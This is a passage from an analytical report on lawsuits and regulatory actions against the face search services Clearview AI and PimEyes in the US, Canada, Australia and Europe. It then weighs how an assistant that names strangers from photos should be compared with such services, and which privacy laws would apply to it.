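The settlement put no new limits on what Clearview could do. Public Citizen, a consumer group that represented two objectors, argued that the settlement effectively made class members endorse the activity they had called unlawful, since they would earn more if Clearview grew. The trial judge approved it anyway in March 2025. When the objectors appealed, a group of state governments supported them and wanted Clearview to at least offer an opt-out nationwide, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed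 Pushback From States* (2025).

The appeals court overturned the approval on 13 July 2026, although the objectors lost on most of the points they cared about. Hamilton and his two colleagues saw nothing inherently wrong with payment in equity or with the lack of an injunction. They thought that getting an injunction would almost certainly have required a trial, which might have used up Clearview's money before it paid anyone, and that the ACLU had already won much of what the class could have asked for. But they sent the case back because every class representative who approved the deal came from one of the four favoured states, so nobody had negotiated for the people who would get one share.

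The class has therefore received neither money nor protection after more than five years. But the litigation hurt Clearview. According to court papers quoted by Biometric Update, the investment and government contracts it depended on dried up during the case. That is a more serious effect than any the European fines are known to have had, even if it was temporary. A bankruptcy might have closed the service or put its index up for sale.

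Clearview has also responded to new state laws, either by extending its opt-out to other states that required one, including California and Virginia, or by no longer doing business in them. It has not responded this way to foreign regulators. An opt-out protects only people who have heard of Clearview and choose to opt out. The New York state senate passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026, but Clearview had not offered residents an opt-out by the time of the ruling.

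### Canada and Australia

Clearview AI left Canada in July 2020 while privacy commissioners there were investigating it. Its customers had included the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. The commissioners later described Clearview's work as mass surveillance. In 2021 the commissioner for British Columbia ordered the company to stop collecting facial images of people in the province and to delete those it had.

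Clearview challenged the order and lost twice, most recently on 18 February 2026 in the province's Court of Appeal. According to *Beyond BC* (2026), an analysis by the Canadian law firm BLG, the judges held that systematically collecting residents' information online can bring a foreign company under provincial law, even after it has stopped doing business in the province. They accepted a narrow reading of the exemption for publicly available information. Even where an exemption applies, the company must have a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

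Clearview argued that it was "entirely indifferent" to where its pictures came from and could not avoid collecting pictures of British Columbians or find those already in its index. The argument has some merit. Clearview says only about a tenth of its pictures carry a location, and a photograph of a woman on a beach in Mexico does not show that she lives in Vancouver. The company might also have to keep her template to recognise and reject new pictures of her. But even imperfect filters would have removed some people, and Biometric Update's *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law* reports that Justice Karen Horsman was unconvinced because Clearview had managed to restrict collection and searches for Illinois.

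A separate Canadian class action, which the Federal Court of Appeal revived in 2025, could become more expensive. It is based on copyright, so the possible claimants are the people who took the photographs. Someone who posted a selfie would qualify, but the claim for a photo her brother took of her would normally be his.

In October 2021, Australia's privacy commissioner also ordered Clearview to stop collecting pictures of Australians and to destroy those it had. Some Australian police forces had tried the service in 2019 and early 2020, but none was using it by the time of the order. A tribunal upheld the main findings in May 2023. In August 2024 a new commissioner announced that she would take no further action, without confirming that Clearview had deleted anything. The ruling may deter Australian police from using Clearview again, but its effect on the company's database is unknown.

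### Limits on buyers and orders to delete

The evidence suggests that American litigation changed the availability of Clearview's searches more than the European fines did, if the 2020 withdrawal is counted as a result of the litigation. The settlement alone accounts for less of the change, since most of the private customers had presumably left by then. The effect of the lawsuits also cannot be separated from that of the bad publicity in the same months, and some retailers might have left anyway.

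Location probably explains much of the difference. Clearview has its headquarters, staff and main customers in the United States, where a judge can punish it for disobeying an order, while the French authority had no Clearview office or bank account it could act against. Clearview also agreed to the Illinois terms, which let it keep the government contracts it valued most, whereas the French order required more and gave it nothing in return.

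A rule about who may buy the service is also easier to enforce than a rule about whose faces the company may keep, because violations are easier to detect. A journalist can look for a retailer with a Clearview login, and a former employee can report one. An inspector checking whether Clearview has deleted the faces of everyone who lives in Greece would need access to its index and some way of knowing who lives there.

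Unpaid fines are therefore a poor guide to how the same laws would affect an assistant. Google and Meta have offices, employees and hundreds of millions of customers in Europe, so they could not ignore a Dutch fine. GDPR fines can also reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A large developer that built an index like Clearview's would have to take seriously the European rules that Clearview has so far ignored with little consequence.

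## Legal action against PimEyes, and whether an unlawful service is a fair comparison

Although PimEyes sells searches to anyone, regulators have done much less about it than about Clearview AI. Five European authorities ruled against Clearview between 2022 and 2024. Only the Hamburg authority is known to have found PimEyes' practices unlawful, and it then decided to take no real action.

### The complaint in Hamburg

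Matthias Marx, an IT security specialist in Hamburg, found his own face in PimEyes' database in 2020 and complained to the city's data protection authority on 31 July. The privacy group noyb began representing him the following May.

noyb's log of the case suggests that the authority doubted early on that a decision would achieve anything. In August 2022 its officials told noyb by phone that they could not enforce one, and noyb asked them to make it anyway. They also thought the Polish authority could not take over unless somebody proved that PimEyes still had an establishment in Poland. noyb sent them information from the Polish company register in October 2023. A year later, according to PPC Land, they asked for paperwork from 2020, which Marx could not immediately find.

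The authority decided the case on 7 November 2025, more than five years after the complaint. It considered PimEyes' practices unlawful and thought the company should have answered Marx's requests to see his data and have it deleted. But it sent PimEyes only an "information letter". According to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*, its reason was that the company is in Dubai and does not respond to enquiries.

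On 30 April 2026 Marx sued the authority, with support from noyb and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. He argues that officials could freeze PimEyes' money in Europe, order its service providers to delete data, or act against its managing director, Giorgi Gobronidze, personally. If Marx wins, the authority will have to reconsider his complaint, but the court will not order PimEyes to do anything. No ruling had been reported by December 2026.

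TRT World's *How a scarily accurate face recognition tool can cause privacy concerns* mentions a German investigation into PimEyes' use of biometric data that began in 2021 and was still open in 2022. Nobody seems to have published a result.

### Complaints in Britain and the United States

In November 2022 the British campaign group Big Brother Watch asked the Information Commissioner to stop PimEyes from processing the faces of people in the UK. The commissioner had fined Clearview six months earlier, and the group argued that PimEyes was breaking the same law while selling to anyone on the internet.

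The commissioner's office opened a case but decided against a formal investigation. It closed the case on 23 March 2023 with "no further action", according to ICO's *IC-228371-K0N0* (2023), a reply to a freedom of information request. It would not release its records because another data protection authority was investigating PimEyes. It withheld them again in December 2025, as shown in ICO's *IC-451044-S1W9* (2025). The public therefore can't tell whether British officials thought PimEyes was lawful, thought they could not enforce a decision, or left the matter to someone else.

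PimEyes' privacy policy of April 2023 claimed that it offered no services in Illinois and had blocked all data that it could reasonably link to residents. Later that month, prosecutors in Cook County, which includes Chicago, searched from a computer and a phone in Illinois for three local public figures and one private citizen, and found all four. The Cook County State's Attorney's *Data Privacy Alert* (2024) warned that PimEyes' conduct might violate the state's biometric privacy law. It advised people to opt out and to cover their names on the identity document they sent, although PimEyes told them to leave the name visible.

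Five Illinois residents sued in May 2023. Madison Record's *Illinois residents allege facial image search engine violates BIPA* (2023) reports that the defendants include Gobronidze, the two founders of PimEyes, five companies linked to it, and Transaction Cloud, which handles online payments. The plaintiffs wanted damages and an order barring PimEyes from collecting biometric data without written consent. More than three years later, there is no public report of a judgment or settlement.

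### The senator's letters

Senator Blackburn first wrote to Gobronidze on 17 September 2025 about the identification of immigration officers. Gobronidze sent an eight-page reply within a week. Blackburn wrote again on 31 October to ask how many accounts PimEyes had suspended for targeting law enforcement and whether it could block such searches. Biometric Update's *Pimeyes responds to US senator's claims of enabling ICE doxing* found no independently verified case of anyone using PimEyes to identify a federal officer. The figure of at least 20 officers therefore rests on the activists' own account.

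In his second reply, on 3 November, Gobronidze wrote that PimEyes had blocked 6,998 accounts and intercepted 7,414 searches since January. He could not say how many involved officers, because the company does not record the occupation of the person searched for. PimEyes had reported blocking only about 150 accounts by June, so the two counts probably cover different things. He also wrote that only 0.08 per cent of the company's 14,424 enforcement actions, or about 12, began with a report from outside. He presented this as a sign of good internal detection, but it may simply be that people seldom find out somebody has searched for them.

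Gobronidze told Biometric Update that regulatory outcomes in the EU and the UK were "proof" that PimEyes does not violate privacy rights. The UK outcome does not prove this, because the commissioner never formally investigated. The Hamburg authority reached the opposite conclusion four days after his second letter. In October 2026 PimEyes still advertised itself as "GDPR Compliant".

Blackburn's letters had no legal force, and the bill she supports would do little about face search. The bill would make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct official duties. An activist could go to prison for posting a name he found through PimEyes, while PimEyes could keep selling searches. Noah Chauvin, a law professor and former Homeland Security lawyer, argues that the bill would violate the First Amendment by punishing people for publishing lawfully obtained information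 of public interest.

### The European ban on scraping faces

The EU's AI Act contains a ban that seems to fit PimEyes. It prohibits AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases through the untargeted scraping of facial images" from the internet or security cameras. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban applies only if someone collects facial images indiscriminately, uses them to build or enlarge a face recognition database, and does so with an AI system.

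PimEyes appears to meet the first two. It gathers faces from across the open web, and it sells alerts about new pictures, which requires it to keep adding to its index. Gobronidze denies that the site does biometric face recognition, but PimEyes credits "advanced face recognition technology" on its home page.

The third condition is more open to dispute. An ordinary program can copy pictures from web pages without any AI, and a neural network can measure the faces afterwards. Germany's justice ministry has argued that the ban does not apply if no AI system does the copying, and researchers for the German parliament read the rule in a similar way. On this reading, almost any face search company could escape the ban by separating the two steps. The Commission's guidelines could also support a broader reading, in which the condition is met if AI turns the copied pictures into a searchable database.

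The German government has an interest in the narrow reading. Journalists used PimEyes to help find Daniela Klette, a former member of the Red Army Faction who had been in hiding for decades. The government now wants to let federal police search the web for faces, through outside companies if necessary. PimEyes told the BBC in 2022 that it was already working with police in Germany and three other countries, according to Biometric Update's *Complaint filed against PimEyes in UK as facial recognition web search options*. If the government buys searches from such a company, the German regulator may find it awkward to shut the company down.

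The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, but Germany had no authority to enforce it for almost 18 months. A law that came into force on 29 July 2026 gave the job to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telephone and energy networks. PCtipp's *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt die KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* reports that the agency now supervises prohibited uses of AI and handles complaints. It can demand documents, test a system, order a company to stop and, if that fails, to withdraw from the EU market. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

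The agency has received a complaint about PimEyes, though it can investigate without one. It declined to say whether it was investigating, and may be doing so confidentially. It had announced no action by December, but a few months is not long for a new regulator. Germans can still subscribe to PimEyes.

### Why decisions are hard to enforce

PimEyes has claimed addresses in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize, and now appears to be in Dubai. Each move raises the question of which authority is responsible, and noyb complains that the Hamburg authority never checked whether the earlier addresses were real. The GDPR requires many foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU, partly so that regulators have somebody to deal with. Lupa.cz describes PimEyes's lack of one as an obstacle to enforcement.

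A regulator could fine PimEyes enough to ruin it, but would then have to find the company's money to collect the fine. If PimEyes had 30,000 subscribers on its cheapest plan, it would earn about $11 million a year, and the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million even for a company that small.

Marx says PimEyes processes subscriptions through a company with a branch in the Netherlands, where officials might be able to freeze payments. Neither the AI Act's ban nor the Hamburg decision obliges payment or hosting companies to stop serving PimEyes. A regulator would have to order them to stop, and a court might have to decide whether the regulator has that power.

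Cutting off card payments would probably deter some customers and so lower the substitution rate, even if the site stayed open by asking for cryptocurrency, as FaceCheck.ID does.

A newer European ban shows how slowly such rules may work. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also prohibited systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. *Perversapps* (Peters, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular "nudify" sites were still available two days later. Two days is too short to test a law, but these sites are hard to pursue for much the same reasons as PimEyes.

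On the day that ban began, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading, according to Berliner Zeitung's *KI-Nacktbilder sind seit 2. Dezember EU-weit verboten*. PimEyes has no mobile app, so pressure on app stores would not affect it, but pressure on search engines might if it made the site harder to find.

Another obstacle for American plaintiffs is that a court must have jurisdiction over the company they sue. In *Gutierrez v. Wemagine.AI LLP*, heard in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, an AI company argued that the court lacked jurisdiction, among other defences, and the judge dismissed the biometric claims against it. PimEyes could try the same argument by citing its policy of avoiding Illinois. The Cook County prosecutors' four searches would help plaintiffs rebut it.

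Large assistant providers are much easier to take legal action against than PimEyes, in Illinois as well as in Europe. Google has settled two cases under Illinois's biometric law, for $100 million and $8.75 million. In 2026 it faced another, from John Adams, who had asked Gemini to turn his picture into a professional portrait. Cities 92.9, an Illinois radio station, reports his claim that Google scanned his face without the written consent that the law requires. Google may win or settle, but it will have to respond. Adams uploaded the photograph himself and Gemini identified nobody, so someone whom an assistant had identified to a stranger would be a more sympathetic plaintiff.

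### Whether to count what exists or what is lawful

Gobronidze has given the plainest argument for including every existing tool in the comparison. He told Biometric Update that even if PimEyes vanished, "anyone armed with a photograph" could still find a name through data brokers, social media and public archives. An assistant's developer could make the same argument and include PimEyes among the alternatives.

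There is a good reason to include PimEyes in the comparison, whatever its legal status. If the man on the train would have used it to find the woman, the site's breaking the law does not make her any safer. Leaving PimEyes out would mean blaming the assistant for harm that would have happened anyway. Gobronidze's own examples are weaker, since a search of data brokers' files usually starts from a name. FaceCheck.ID, a face search engine, would have been a better example.

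The opposing view is that a company may not excuse itself by pointing to a practice that regulators have condemned. A pharmacist who sells opioids without prescriptions can't defend himself by saying his customers could have gone to a dealer. Counting unlawful services in the comparison also makes an assistant appear less harmful the longer PimEyes evades regulators, so a large company would benefit from the regulators' failure to shut PimEyes down.

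Much of this dispute comes from treating two questions as one. PimEyes is relevant to the factual question of how many more people an assistant would expose. But its existence is a poor excuse for exposing them, because whether the assistant's developer is entitled to do so is a legal and moral question. Similarly, a pharmacist who sold drugs illegally would lose his licence even if some of his customers would otherwise have gone to a dealer.

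Even the factual estimate depends partly on the law, because an assistant launched today might still be in use when regulators act. In the invented example used earlier, 1,000 people misuse an assistant in a year, and 600 of them would otherwise have used a face search service. Suppose that if only PimEyes closed, 200 of those 600 would give up and the other 400 would find a rival, and that if every service closed, all 600 would give up.

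| Services available | Would have found another way | Misuses the assistant adds |
|---|---|---|
| All of today's services | 600 | 400 |
| All except PimEyes | 400 | 600 |
| None | 0 | 1,000 |

The last two figures are probably too low, because people still using PimEyes when it closed might also move to the assistant. The bottom row also assumes that nobody could ask around or look through staff pages, though people still could.

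Suppose the analyst sees a 10 per cent chance that every service will be closed for the year and a 90 per cent chance that all will stay open. The expected number of added misuses is then 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 460, which is closer to the 400 expected with today's services than to the 1,000 expected without them. More than six years after Marx complained, a low probability of closure seems reasonable for the near future, though his lawsuit or action by the Bundesnetzagentur could raise it.

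Launching an assistant that names people would also make enforcing existing law much less useful, even if it added few victims in its first year. A comparison with today's market misses this harm. In the example, if regulators closed every service while assistants still refused to name people, all 600 misuses would stop. If an assistant named people by then, all 600 could happen through it instead, and the closures would protect almost nobody.

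Comparing assistants only with lawful tools also has problems. PimEyes may be unlawful in Hamburg but lawful in Ohio, so the same assistant would have a different baseline in each place. The Hamburg finding is one authority's opinion, which PimEyes disputes and no court is known to have reviewed. An analyst who excluded every service that someone had called illegal would be predicting how courts will rule.

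For these reasons, a developer estimating the number of victims should start from the services people can use now and allow for the chance that some will close. It should also publish an estimate for a world without those services, so readers can compare the two figures and see how much the developer's case depends on PimEyes staying open.

### Which laws would apply to an assistant

An assistant could get a name from its weights, from a gallery its developer built, or from another company's face search service. The same laws would apply differently to each, and courts have settled very little about how.

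| Source of the name | GDPR | Illinois biometric law | AI Act's scraping ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Probably applies | Untested | Probably does not apply |
| The developer's own gallery | Applies | Applies | Applies if the developer scraped faces indiscriminately |
| Another company's service | Probably applies | Unclear | Probably applies only to the service |

A gallery is the clearest case because it consists of face templates, and both the GDPR and the Illinois law would normally require consent from the people in it. A conference could get consent from everyone who enrolled, but not from the passers-by whose faces the software would also have to measure.

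The scraping ban would cover a developer that copied faces from all over the web. It is less clear that it would cover Meta using photographs people had uploaded to Instagram, since Meta would be reading its own servers. If that isn't scraping, Meta, which has one of the largest collections of faces, could avoid a ban that stopped its rivals, though it would still need consent under the GDPR.

Parametric recognition leaves no list of templates for an inspector to find. The GDPR restricts the use of biometric data to identify people, so the purpose probably matters. An assistant that turns a holiday picture into numbers to describe the beach is not identifying anyone, but if it uses those numbers to name the woman in the picture, it is doing what the rule was written to restrict, even if nobody designed the numbers as a face template.

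Illinois plaintiffs have been suing companies for years over training AI on photographs. Perkins Coie's *New Biometrics Lawsuits Signal Potential Legal Risks in AI* (2020) described the first of these suits. One was against IBM, which had taken pictures from the photo site Flickr and annotated the faces, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric privacy suits leveled against IBM and Clearview AI in Illinois*. More recently, users sued the storage site Photobucket over a plan to sell old pictures, and the face data in them, for training. They relied on the laws of several states, according to Biometric Update's *US courts training plaintiffs and defendants on repurposing biometric data*. IBM had deliberately labelled faces, though. Someone suing over a chatbot would have to show that learning from captions also counts as collecting face geometry, which the families suing Meta now claim it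 does.

A model's weights are probably not a "facial recognition database" either, so the scraping ban may not cover them. EU legislators dealt with general-purpose systems more directly in the newer ban on sexual images, which also applies when a developer has failed to add reasonable safeguards. They could write a similar rule for assistants that name strangers, but the Act doesn't have one now.

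An assistant that sent photographs to PimEyes would not build or enlarge a database, particularly if PimEyes processes uploaded pictures only briefly, as Gobronidze says. The scraping ban would therefore probably apply to PimEyes and not to the assistant's developer. The developer faces a greater risk under the GDPR, because it would be sending a picture of a stranger's face to a company whose service a European regulator considers unlawful.

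The legal position in Illinois is uncertain, but one case suggests that plaintiffs would sue the assistant's developer. A temporary worker sued Amazon because the job agency Wonolo had used Amazon's software to scan her face. A federal judge dismissed the claim because Amazon's only relevant link to Illinois was through Wonolo, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon immune to BIPA this time, biometric privacy suit filed against PimEyes*. If OpenAI bought searches from PimEyes, its position would be closer to Wonolo's, since OpenAI would deal with the public while PimEyes supplied the searches.

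Users would face less legal risk. The GDPR generally exempts purely personal activities, and the AI Act exempts private individuals from the duties it places on professional users. The man on the train might therefore break neither law by looking the woman up, although stalking her afterwards could be a crime. If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, no company would handle the picture. Berliner Zeitung notes that it is still unclear how authorities will treat locally installed models under the ban on sexual images, and a ban on naming strangers would raise the same problem.
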